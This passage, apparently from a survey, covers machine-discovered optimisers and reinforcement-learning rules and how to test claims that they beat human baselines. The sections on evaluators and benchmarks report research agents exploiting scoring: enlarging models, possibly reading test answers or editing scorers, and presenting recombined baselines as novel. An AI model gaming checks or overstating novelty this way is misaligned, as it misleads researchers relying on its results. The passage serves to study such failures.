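Black-box distillation trains one network, the student, to give the same outputs as a finished network, the teacher. Goldie and colleagues trained one student of the teacher's size and one with layers half as wide. They fed artificial inputs to the teacher and student and minimised the squared difference between their outputs, so the student's training used no new experience from the environments. They then tested versions of the student on the meta-training tasks and kept the best. A student may generalise better than its teacher because imitation tends to smooth out the teacher's quirks.

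Symbolic distillation also imitates the teacher, but the result is a formula. Goldie and colleagues used PySR, a symbolic regression program that evolves formulas by mutation and crossover and scores them on how closely they match the teacher's outputs. They kept the most accurate formula it found. Lu and colleagues had already derived a two-line formula by hand from learned policy optimisation (LPO).

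For the last method, Goldie and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write code in the same kind of loop as DiscoPOP. The first prompt described the slot's inputs and gave one known algorithm as a starting point.

The comparison left out evolving formulas directly, the method that produced the Lion optimizer. That method needs tens of thousands of evaluations, and in reinforcement learning each one means training an agent in a simulator. The evaluations are also hard to run in parallel, because a GPU can easily run many networks of the same shape at once but not programs with different structures.

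### OPEN and the other slots

The policy penalty is the one LPO learns, and here it takes seven combinations of the probability ratio $r$ and the advantage $A$ as inputs. The plain optimiser takes eight inputs: the parameter's value, its gradient, and six running averages of the gradient with different memory lengths. LPG takes 19.

The optimiser with the most inputs is OPEN, which Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, built around three problems of reinforcement learning. The data keep changing as the agent improves, some neurons fall silent and stop learning, and the agent has to keep exploring. OPEN therefore also receives the progress through the training run, the progress through the current batch of experience, the depth of the parameter's layer, and the dormancy of the neuron that the parameter feeds. For neuron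 $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons with outputs $h$, dormancy is:

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average of } |h_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} \text{average of } |h_k|}$$

If four neurons have average outputs of 3, 1, 0 and 0, their scores are also 3, 1, 0 and 0, because the layer's average is 1. Despite the name, a score of 0 means the neuron is silent.

From these inputs, a small recurrent network produces three numbers, $m$, $e$ and $\delta$, for each parameter. The update is:

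$$u = \alpha_1\, m\, e^{\alpha_2 e} + \alpha_3\, \delta\, \epsilon$$

In the exponent, $\alpha_2 e$ is a small constant times the network's output $e$, so updates can range over many orders of magnitude. The last term multiplies random noise $\epsilon$ by an amount set by the network. This term applies only to the policy, where it encourages exploration and can reactivate a silent neuron that receives no gradient. OPEN then subtracts the average update from every update to keep training stable. Meta-training took about one GPU-month, a tiny fraction of what VeLO needed.

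The 2025 study tested OPEN with its memory and in a feed-forward version without it. OPEN has 20 inputs for symbolic distillation, because the size and sign of each gradient or average count as separate inputs and the random noise counts as one more.

### What the error bars cover

Goldie and colleagues meta-trained the penalty and the two feed-forward optimisers once on the simulated four-legged robot Ant and once on four simplified Atari games from MinAtar. They then tested the rules on ten environments: these five, three other simulated robots, CartPole and the survival game Craftax-Classic. For the recurrent OPEN, they used the existing optimiser from 2024, which had been meta-trained on MinAtar. They meta-trained LPG on grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar.

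Goldie and colleagues trained 16 agents with each rule in each environment, using different random seeds, but ran each search only once because of the cost. The error bars therefore don't include variation between searches, which can be large. For example, separate runs of the search behind Lion ended with very different fitness.

| Slot | Inputs | Best on meta-training tasks | Best on other tasks |
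|---|---|---|---|
| Policy penalty | 7 | Network and distilled versions | Language model |
| Plain optimiser | 8 | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN, feed-forward | 20 | Network or same-size student | Network or same-size student |
| OPEN, recurrent | 20 | Original network | Language model |
| LPG | 19 | – | Distilled networks |

### The policy penalty

o3-mini's penalties did significantly worse than the network and its distilled versions on the tasks used for the search, but did best on the other tasks. Goldie and colleagues expected this because the proposals stayed close to PPO's own penalty, which already works in many environments.

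The printed conversation for this slot shows how short the path from PPO could be. The model's first proposal crashed. Its corrected version scored 0.975, against 0.970 for PPO, and the next two proposals scored 0.941 and 0.630. The corrected version is also the best penalty found for Ant. For a positive advantage, and once $\log r$ exceeds PPO's constant $\epsilon$, it is:

$$D = |A|\,(\log r - \epsilon)^2$$

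A matching expression covers negative advantages. The best penalty for MinAtar uses $x = (\log r)/\epsilon$:

$$D = \max\Big(0,\; A\,\Big[\tfrac{x^2}{2} - \log\big(1+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\big)\Big]\Big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the penalties are:

| Penalty | $A = 2$, $r = 1.5$ | $A = -2$, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Proposal for Ant | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Proposal for MinAtar | 1.88 | 0 |

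Both proposals follow PPO's general idea but differ from it considerably in strength. The MinAtar penalty never restrains the policy from abandoning an action with a negative advantage. The study compares discovered rules only with one another, so it is unclear whether either proposal improves on PPO in new environments.

### The plain optimiser and its learning rate

For the plain optimiser, o3-mini gave the best results on both old and new tasks. The network meta-trained on Ant failed to learn, and so did the students distilled from it, because distillation can't correct a teacher's faults. The formula distilled from the MinAtar network produced invalid numbers in new environments.

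The model's rule for Ant adds a blend of two running averages to the gradient, then multiplies the sum by 1.05 if the blend and the gradient have the same sign and by 0.95 if they don't. This is a very mild form of the idea behind PowerSign. Optimisers of this kind are common in the text that language models train on.

The comparison also favoured the language model. Its rules have a learning rate, which Goldie and colleagues had tuned for plain gradient descent in every environment, including the test environments. The tuned values were 0.00025 for CartPole, 0.053 for the robot Humanoid and 1.17 for Space Invaders. The neural optimisers had no such setting. A neural optimiser with an adjustable learning rate, such as Celo2, would have made the comparison fairer.

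### Why the proposals for OPEN failed

On feed-forward OPEN, both the language model and symbolic distillation failed badly. The formula that PySR found for Ant simplifies to about:

$$u = -0.00041 - 0.00014\,c\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the random input, and $c$ always lies between 0.76 and 1. The formula ignores the direction of the gradient, so it can't train anything. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and with 20 inputs PySR returned one that was almost constant.

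The language model's rule for Ant uses nearly all the inputs, but it multiplies each update by one minus the layer's depth. The prompt defines depth as 1 for the final layer, so the rule would never change that layer. The rule also divides by dormancy plus 0.0000001, which makes the update for a silent neuron ten million times as large as for a neuron with a dormancy score of 1. These two lines probably explain much of the failure.

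Early in training, the rule for MinAtar takes the square root of the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 1, a gradient of 0.0001 would then move a parameter by roughly 0.01, a hundred times as far as gradient descent would. The learning rates that had suited the starting algorithm were wrong for this rule.

The prompt may have made things worse. Its example divides by dormancy without guarding against zero. It also defines the running averages so that a constant of 0.9 gives most of the weight to the newest gradient. This is the reverse of the usual convention, which the Adam code in another prompt follows.

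### Rules with a memory

A recurrent optimiser may run for tens of thousands of steps while an agent trains, but Goldie and colleagues could distil the recurrent OPEN only on sequences of 20 or 100 steps, and the student models performed poorly. They did not try symbolic distillation on recurrent rules. With LPG's 19 inputs and a window of 20 steps, the search for a formula would have to consider 380 variables.

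For recurrent OPEN, o3-mini started from Adam and produced a rule that beat the original network in new environments. The rule is very similar to Adam. It mixes a fast and a slow running average according to the layer's depth, shrinks the updates for very active neurons and adds a little noise. o3-mini found this rule early, and its later attempts to use more of the inputs did much worse. The rule also used a learning rate tuned for Adam in each environment, so the result is mainly evidence that a tuned variant of Adam transfers better than a network fitted to four small games.

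LPG was the only algorithm for which o3-mini made no proposals. The vector that an LPG agent predicts has no preset meaning, so Goldie and colleagues had no practical known algorithm to put in the first prompt. Distilling LPG into a network of the same size or a smaller one raised the average score on MinAtar, although the same-size student's error bars overlapped with the teacher's. The smaller student often did worse than its teacher elsewhere. It may have worked here because LPG's network is large, with about 200,000 parameters compared with about 1,000 in OPEN's.

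The language model search needed far fewer evaluations. Such searches usually evaluate tens of algorithms, while the evolution strategies here used 64 candidates in every generation. Goldie and colleagues recommend a language model when a slot has few, easily understood inputs and a good algorithm to start from, and a neural network when it has many inputs. They also suggest trying same-size distillation on any network without a long memory, because it takes little computation. They found no support for the Lion paper's claim that symbolic rules generalise better.

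### What newer models might change

Goldie and colleagues presented the study in August 2025, and o3-mini was released in January of that year. o3-mini is far behind the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with a newer model.

The closest follow-up is DiscoBench, a set of discovery tasks built by Goldie and colleagues (2026). They tested three open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B, as agents that could run their own experiments. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of them, produced valid code in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one part of an algorithm, and in 40.5% when it had to write every part. In a separate test on reinforcement learning, they tried all 63 combinations of six parts, and every model's success rate fell as the number of parts grew.

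Even valid solutions rarely beat the standard human code. The study rates solutions with Elo scores, as in chess. On tasks with one part to write, the ratings imply that the human code would win about 63% of comparisons with DeepSeek-V3.2's code on the datasets used in the search and 68% on new ones. These agents mostly started from empty files, which is harder than o3-mini's task. The warm start that made DeepSeek-V3.2's code valid more often also raised its rating from 899 to 1101.

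The failure on feed-forward OPEN is the result most likely to depend on the model. A stronger model should detect that a rule freezes the final layer and make better use of 20 inputs. The prompt also matters. Goldie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the agent's prompt 30 times. DeepSeek-V3.2's rating on new datasets was 1067 when each rewrite used a new task, compared with 965 when every rewrite used the same task.

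Whether a search needs a known starting algorithm depends partly on the model and partly on how researchers set up the search. The newer agents can write valid code from an empty file, but researchers still choose to start them from known algorithms. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Pro and began with standard algorithms for learning to play games. The quality of the starting code also still matters. On nine tasks, Li and colleagues started RLDiscover separately from their own SAC code and from open-source code, and the search only narrowed the average gap in scores from 23.4% to 13.1%. The open-source start finished ahead on eight of the tasks, though two of those leads were negligible.

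Distillation doesn't use a language model, so a better one would not change its results. Symbolic regression would still struggle with 20 inputs, and student models would still copy a poor teacher. The advantage of a tuned learning rate comes from the design of the comparison, and tuning after the search also favoured the rules in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. A fair repetition would give every method the same number of tuning runs in each new environment and run each search several times.

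## Testing whether a discovered algorithm is better

A computer can check 4,096 equations to verify that AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices works for every pair of them. No such check exists for a learning algorithm. Saying that a new optimiser is better than AdamW is a statistical claim about models, datasets and training lengths that nobody has tried yet, based on a small sample of noisy training runs. A search makes this evidence harder to interpret, because it tries thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

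### The best of a thousand equal candidates

Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally good optimisers, and each trains a small network once. The networks' true average accuracy is 75%, but the initial weights and the order of the data are random, so the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the 1,000 will be on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, at about 76.6%. The search seems to have gained 1.6 points, although no optimiser is better than any other. With ten candidates, the best score would be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and with 10,000, about 3.9.

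Retesting the winner with new random seeds removes the selection bias. If we use the winner to train 20 more networks, their average accuracy will be close to 75%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. This average has to exclude the original score, because we picked the candidate for that score. Choosing again after the retest brings some of the bias back. If we retest the top 20 candidates on four new seeds each, the best of the 20 averages will still be about half a point too high, so we need to test the final winner on another set of seeds.

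Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $s_q$ and $s_n$, the expected share is:

$$\frac{\text{true lead}}{\text{observed lead}} = \frac{s_q^2}{s_q^2 + s_n^2}$$

When the variance in scores caused by random seeds equals the variance in true quality among candidates, on average half of the top candidate's measured lead over the mean candidate is real. Scoring every candidate on four seeds raises that share to 80%, but the search then takes four times as much compute.

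Detecting whether an algorithm has adapted to the search tasks requires testing it on new tasks, not just with new seeds. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 140 tasks in which a language-model agent tries to improve one part of a machine learning system, and each task tests the result in at least three settings. In one experiment, two search systems, OpenEvolve and one that retrained its language model during the search, received scores from only two of the settings. Scores in those settings held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden setting fell.

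### Results that change with scale

Programs in the search that found Lion often got worse on a larger task while their fitness kept rising, and VeLO lost its advantage on models with hundreds of millions of parameters. Researchers can't avoid using small tasks, but they can check how well results on those tasks predict results on larger ones. Lyu and colleagues accept a reduced version of a task only if the known methods rank in the same order on it as in the published results. This is a sensible minimum, though a new method may scale differently from all the known ones.

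The scale of a test includes batch size as well as model size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP, a hand-designed method that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system, gave the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million, SOAP fell to third and the older method Shampoo came first, so a comparison at a single batch size could have favoured either method.

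A common way to predict results at larger scales is to fit a curve to small training runs. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the usual formula for the loss is:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted this curve separately for five optimisers, using models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. When they left out one training run at a time, the constants varied widely. For Shampoo, $B$ was 96 with a standard deviation of 973. Very different pairs of $B$ and $\beta$ fit the small runs almost equally well, so comparing the fitted constants of two optimisers is unreliable. They instead fitted the five constants once, for AdamW, and gave every other optimiser just two factors, which multiply $N$ and $D$. A factor of 1.2 on $D$ means that the optimiser gets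 as much from 100 billion tokens as AdamW gets from 120 billion. This greatly reduced extrapolation errors.

### How weak baselines inflate a result

Developers of a new optimiser have more reason to tune it than to tune AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many papers had used the same AdamW settings, taken from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore have seemed twice as fast as AdamW only because AdamW was poorly tuned.

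Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimisers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped. They measured speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimiser used. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, although earlier papers had often claimed a factor of two. The fastest optimisers, including Muon and SOAP, treat each layer's weights as a matrix. Their speed-up fell from about 1.3 or 1.4 on the smallest models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved scores on downstream tasks.

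Lion, the only automatically discovered optimiser in the comparison, performed much like AdamW. It was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with 0.1, so testing both with the same settings would have been unfair to one of them.

For a second large comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. On a model with 124 million parameters, Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but caught up with AdamW when batches were 16 times as large. It fell behind again at 720 million parameters, despite batches of a million tokens. In these two studies, Lion's dependable advantage for language models is its lower memory use.

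The two studies disagree about other optimisers. Muon beat MARS, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise, in the first study but lost to it in the second. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size and partly to differences in tuning. Semenov and colleagues also found that the default settings of popular training software can decide the outcome. In a set-up close to one where SOAP had originally beaten AdamW, AdamW won when they used stronger weight decay, let the learning rate fall further and removed an extra loss term.

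Researchers also disagree about whether the speed-ups shrink as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for each model's width and depth. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly vanished. Qiu and colleagues also explain why small errors in loss cause large errors in the estimated speed-up. If loss falls with computation $C$ as $C^{-0.05}$, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in computation $1/0.05 = 20$ times as large, so a 2% error in the loss becomes an error of about 40% in the estimated computation.

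Newer results support the matrix-based methods at larger scales. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary weight decay caused the shrinking gains. Its method, Hyperball, keeps the size of each weight matrix and each update constant. Combined with Muon, it cut the data needed by 20–30%, or gave an equivalent speed-up, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. But *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduced the training behaviour of a Hyperball-style optimiser by changing only Muon's learning rate schedule, which shows that a baseline can be weak because of its schedule as well as its constants.

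The result can also depend on whether the algorithms are given equal amounts of data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two small image tasks. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 matched pairs of runs. With equal time, AdamW was ahead on the language models, because optimiser steps took up more than half of Muon's training time. Faster code or larger models could reverse that result.

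### Evaluators that measure the wrong thing

An evaluator's score only approximates what researchers want, so a search can find algorithms that score well without being better. If the evaluator compares models after a fixed number of steps, a candidate can win by doing much more computation in each step. If candidate code can read the test answers or change the scoring program, it may get a high score without learning anything. A bug can also produce a misleading score, for example by recording a crashed run as having zero error.

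Enlarging the model is a common shortcut. When Lyu and colleagues removed their limit on the number of parameters, some agents used a larger model instead of improving the method, and a few of these submissions beat the best human baseline. With the limit in place, the evaluator automatically rejects models that exceed it.

Instructions alone are a weaker safeguard than technical restrictions. Kitharidis and colleagues told their language model not to run a hidden search inside its programs, but their software ran whatever the model wrote, so they had to audit the final programs. It is safer to keep the scoring code and test data where the candidate program can't reach them, and to recalculate the score from the program's predictions. People should still read the winning code, since automatic checks only catch the shortcuts that somebody anticipated.

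### When the language model already knows the answer

Language models are trained on many papers about standard datasets and the methods that work on them. A model may reproduce settings known to work well on CIFAR-10, which inflates its score there, or a published method that its users mistake for a discovery. Testing on a dataset created after the model's training ended helps with inflated scores, but it doesn't show whether a method is new, because an old method can also work well on new data.

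Lyu and colleagues turned off web search and used the strongest known method they could reproduce as a baseline for each task. An agent that only recalls that method can match the baseline but not beat it, though a program that beats the baseline may still combine several methods from the literature.

Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines they had seen and presented the result as new. New components were rare and usually came without a reason why they should help. Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission's code resembled each baseline, then averaged the baselines' scores with these similarities $s_i$ as weights:

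$$q = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,b_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

If a program has a similarity of 0.6 to a baseline that scores 50 and 0.2 to one that scores 20, $q$ is 42.5. Programs with a higher $q$ tended to score higher, and this tendency was stronger among programs from the three weaker models. This suggests that much of their success came from copying the better baselines.

Novelty is hard to prove for any search method. Swish turned out to be identical to a function that people had already proposed. The search that found Swish at least reached it independently, whereas a language model's "discovery" may have been in its training data. A thorough literature review can show that an idea is old, but it can't prove that the idea is new. A claim of better performance is easier to test, and it can be true even if the idea isn't new.

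### DiscoGen and its hidden tests

Most benchmarks for research agents score a method on the same datasets the agent used to develop it. Goldie and colleagues (2026) built DiscoGen to score methods on separate datasets. It generates discovery tasks from a short configuration file, which specifies a field such as image classification, the parts of the algorithm the agent must write, and two groups of datasets, called meta-train and meta-test. The agent can run experiments on the meta-train datasets. DiscoGen creates the code for the meta-test datasets only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't find out what they are. It also restores all the files the agent wasn't supposed to change.

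For a field with $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the software, the number of tasks is:

$$6\,b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The 6 is the product of three possible goals (performance, speed or energy use) and two kinds of starting code. There are $2^m - 1$ ways to choose at least one part for the agent to write. Each dataset can go in the meta-train group, the meta-test group or neither, which gives $3^d$ arrangements, and the other terms in the last factor subtract the arrangements that leave either group empty. Language modelling has three parts, four datasets and two versions, so it has $6 \times 2 \times 7 \times 50 = 4{,}200$ tasks.

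The 14 fields contain about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of these belong to one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning. Many of the tasks differ only slightly, so the total is a poor measure of variety. Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling the fields evenly.

In DiscoBench, the fixed set of DiscoGen tasks described earlier, many of the agents' failures were simple syntax errors or code that assumed the data would have the same dimensions as the meta-train data. Even when Goldie and colleagues kept running each model until it had three valid solutions per task, the standard human algorithms had the highest rating. The human code's lead was slightly larger on new datasets, which they see as a sign of meta-overfitting by the agents. This evidence is weak, because the change is within the margin of error and one of the three models improved its rating on the new datasets.

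Their experiment with automatically rewritten prompts is clearer evidence that hidden tests matter. On the meta-train datasets, the prompt developed on five tasks had a higher rating (1063) than the prompt developed on 30 (1047). On the meta-test datasets, the five-task prompt was rated 978 and the 30-task prompt 1067, so choosing by the meta-train results alone would have selected the worse prompt.

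### What agents do when asked for a better algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten complete research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve each algorithm and can test its ideas on a quick proxy measure. It submits only its code, which the evaluator runs from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scores with a measure the agent couldn't access. The evaluator runs and scores the project's original code in the same way.

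The ten projects use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a scale on which the original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best conceivable result scores 1. One task removes weights from a language model while keeping its perplexity low. The original method gives a perplexity of 53.4, and the lowest possible value is 1. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, they compare logarithms. For a submission that reaches 16.2:

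$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log 53.4 - \log 16.2}{\log 53.4 - \log 1} \approx 0.37$$

They tested six models from mid-2026, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent scored below the original algorithm or produced nothing usable. The scale makes the agents look weaker than they were, because some of its top scores are impossible. For example, a perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every word of real text with certainty, which no model can do.

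Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 altered only how the training run was carried out, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through its loss, its update rule, its data or the signals it learned from. These 122 had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. The share of submissions that changed how the model learned was 8% at the lowest level of reasoning effort and 64% at the highest. Stronger language models made such changes more often, so the difference in scores is partly due to differences between the language models.

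High scores didn't always reflect a better version of the original algorithm. One project uses reinforcement learning to teach a language model to solve puzzles, and with the original code the model solves 17% of new ones. Agents in five configurations reached 100% by generating many puzzles, calculating the best moves and training the model to imitate them. This was a sensible solution to the task, but it only works when a program can already calculate the right answers. Excluding this project lowers the best configuration's average score from 0.288 to 0.209.

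On MLS-Bench, the best human methods averaged 42.6 points over all 12 fields, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models from early 2026, averaged 36.0. In the field that includes optimisers, however, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods scored 41.3. Agents could therefore beat good baselines in some areas, but not consistently.

In a separate test, Lyu and colleagues gave agents five language-model tasks, with models of 51 million to 345 million parameters, and let them decide how to spend their computation. Four of the five agents did worse with this freedom than with a fixed schedule of full-size runs. They too evidently had trouble choosing which small experiments to trust.

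### A protocol for a convincing claim

Suppose a search has produced an optimiser that seems to train language models better than AdamW. The following procedure would make the claim convincing:

1. Write down the exact claim before the final tests, including whether "better" means less data, less time or less memory.
2. Run the whole search several times and report every winner. A single good result may be due to luck, and it says little about the search method.
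3. Choose among the winners using tasks and seeds that the search did not use, then freeze the code.
4. Tune AdamW, Muon and Lion with as many trials as the new optimiser gets, over equally generous ranges. Repeat the tuning at each model size and batch size, or use a scaling method that has worked for that optimiser.
5. Train models of at least three sizes, the largest well beyond anything in the search, with more than one batch size and training length. Compare the losses only at the end of training, because the curves can cross as the learning rate falls.
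6. Give each pair of runs the same initial weights and data order, so that some of the noise cancels. If the differences between paired runs average 0.003 and have a standard deviation of 0.004, it takes about eight pairs for the average to be twice its standard error.
7. Use the final test data once, and publish the code along with the results of the tasks where the optimiser lost.

Akhtar and colleagues followed much of this procedure on a small budget. They tried 23 settings for each optimiser on each task, trained with the best settings on five matched seeds, and fixed all their decisions before looking at the test data. They used only one seed to choose the settings, so luck may have affected the choice. They also measured how much the result depended on tuning. With one setting picked at random from the 23, AdamW's average loss over training was 7.5% worse than with its best setting,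 and Muon's was 13.7% worse. With ten random settings to choose from, both were less than 1% worse. People with little time for tuning may therefore get less from Muon than a well-tuned comparison suggests.

### What a convergence proof adds

A convergence proof shows that an optimiser will approach a solution, often at a guaranteed minimum speed, on every problem that meets certain conditions. Experiments can't provide this guarantee because they cover only the problems tested. A proof can also reveal what an algorithm does. For example, researchers proved that Lion's weight decay limits the size of every weight.

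A convergence proof doesn't show that one optimiser is better than another in practice, because the guaranteed speed applies to the worst case and real networks rarely meet the proof's conditions exactly. AdamW became the standard even though it can fail to converge on some smooth functions. Semenov and colleagues tested ADOPT, a variant designed to fix this problem, but two other optimisers did best on their largest models.

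Dang and colleagues tested directly whether a proof gives good practical advice. They derived a limit on how far Muon can be from a solution after training on a total amount of data $\tau$ with batches of size $B$. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the step size $\gamma$, it is:

$$\frac{c_1 B}{\tau\gamma} + c_2\gamma, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{c_1 B}{c_2\,\tau}}$$

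Training with larger batches takes fewer steps, so each step should be longer. According to this formula, a batch 16 times as large needs a learning rate four times as high. On an image task, the formula gave a loss within 0.006 of the loss from full retuning, but on a language model with batches of a million tokens or more, it did worse than leaving the learning rate unchanged.

Theory can help explain why the rankings of algorithms change. In a simplified model of training with noisy gradients, Dang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can perform better with small batches, while Newton's method, which adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss, performs better with large ones. This can happen even when both use the best possible learning rate and momentum, so tuning alone can't guarantee that a result at one batch size will hold at another.

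## Working out why a discovered algorithm works

Careful tests can show that a discovered algorithm beats its rivals without showing why. Knowing the reason helps people decide which parts to keep and predict where the algorithm will fail. People can read a symbolic rule to see what it computes, but some of those computations may contribute nothing to the result. One evolved program described below has 16 constants and several lines that can never have any effect. To find out what matters, researchers have to change the algorithm, or rebuild it from a few ideas, and measure what happens.

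### Momentum and clipping inside a neural network

A black-box rule has no lines of code to read, so researchers have to start from its behaviour. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues meta-trained a separate optimiser for each of four small tasks. The simplest was linear regression, and the largest was an image network with 82,250 parameters. Each optimiser was a recurrent network that received only the gradient as input. On its own task, each had a lower average training loss than tuned versions of Adam, RMSProp and momentum.

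To see what an optimiser was doing at a given moment, researchers froze its memory and plotted the parameter change against the gradient. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Momentum moves the line up or down, RMSProp makes it steeper or shallower, and gradient clipping flattens both ends so that huge gradients can't cause huge steps. The learned optimisers' plots also flattened at the ends. The amount of clipping depended on the task. In linear regression, the gradients were rarely large enough to reach the flat part.

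They found momentum by studying how the memory changes. If the gradient stays at zero, the memory settles into a state that no longer changes. Close to that state the network behaves almost linearly, and its memory splits into independent components that each follow the rule:

$$v_{k+1} = \beta\,v_k + \alpha\,g + \text{constant}$$

This is ordinary momentum with the constant $\beta$. Only one or two components seemed to matter on most of the tasks. Some optimisers had a $\beta$ exactly equal to the best hand-tuned momentum constant, and these performed the same as tuned momentum.

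Two of the optimisers had also learned a learning-rate schedule. Their memory began far from its resting state, and the plotted line changed steepness as the memory settled, even with no gradient coming in. All four reduced their learning rate after large gradients, as RMSProp does, but they did it by moving the memory to a region where the line was shallower. Maheswaranathan and colleagues consider this mechanism new.

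On the image task, the optimiser also used lower learning rates for biases than for weights. Maheswaranathan and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, since the optimiser may have been responding to another difference between biases and weights, such as the size of their gradients. An intervention gives stronger evidence, as when researchers altered DiscoRL's predictions and saw its targets change. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also say that they lack a full picture of how the mechanisms work together. Such a picture could be tested by building an optimiser from these mechanisms alone and checking whether it performs as well as the network.

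### Learned optimisers rewritten as formulas

Symbolic distillation produces a rebuilt version of this kind. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, applied it to several learned optimisers, including one with the design that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced. From the 20 most recent gradients, they obtained this formula for the parameter change at step $t$:

$$\Delta\theta_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\text{asinh}(t)}\left[\text{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\right]$$

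The factor in front is a schedule that makes steps about 40 times smaller at step 100 than at step 1. The sum over past gradients works like momentum, and the $\tanh$ limits the influence of any one gradient. The function $\text{erfc}$ lies between 0 and 2, so the square bracket lies between $-1$ and 1, which clips the whole update. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanisms by studying the memory.

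Zheng and colleagues checked the method on optimisers whose formulas they knew. It recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a constant of 0.6, the weights on the four gradients before the current one should be 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.13, and the method gave 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12. It did worse on Adam, where its formula reproduced 89% of the variation in the updates and contained $\text{asinh}$ terms that Adam doesn't have. An unfamiliar term in a distilled formula may therefore come from the fitting process rather than the network.

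The formulas also performed worse than the networks they imitated. On a larger digit-recognition network than the one used in meta-training, the best learned optimiser reached a loss of 0.08 and its formula 0.09. For an optimiser that received only raw gradients, the loss was 0.19 with the network and 0.33 with the formula, although results varied widely between runs. The best optimiser's inputs already included the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ from Adam, and its formula is a weighted sum of clipped inputs. Part of what made it work was therefore designed by people rather than discovered.

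A formula needs far less memory than a recurrent network, so Zheng and colleagues could adjust its constants on ResNet-50, an image network with 23.5 million parameters. The adjusted formula trained ResNet-50 to 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.31% for the best listed version of gradient descent with momentum. This small difference is weak evidence of an improvement, especially since they had adjusted the formula on the same network.

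### How people read learned policy optimisation

The network in learned policy optimisation (LPO) has only two underlying inputs, the probability ratio $r$ and the advantage $A$, so its whole behaviour fits on one picture. Lu and colleagues drew a heat map of the slope of LPO's objective with respect to $r$. Where the slope is positive, training makes the action more likely, and where it is negative, less likely. They picked out two features that also appeared in networks trained on other tasks, and wrote a penalty $D$ to reproduce them:

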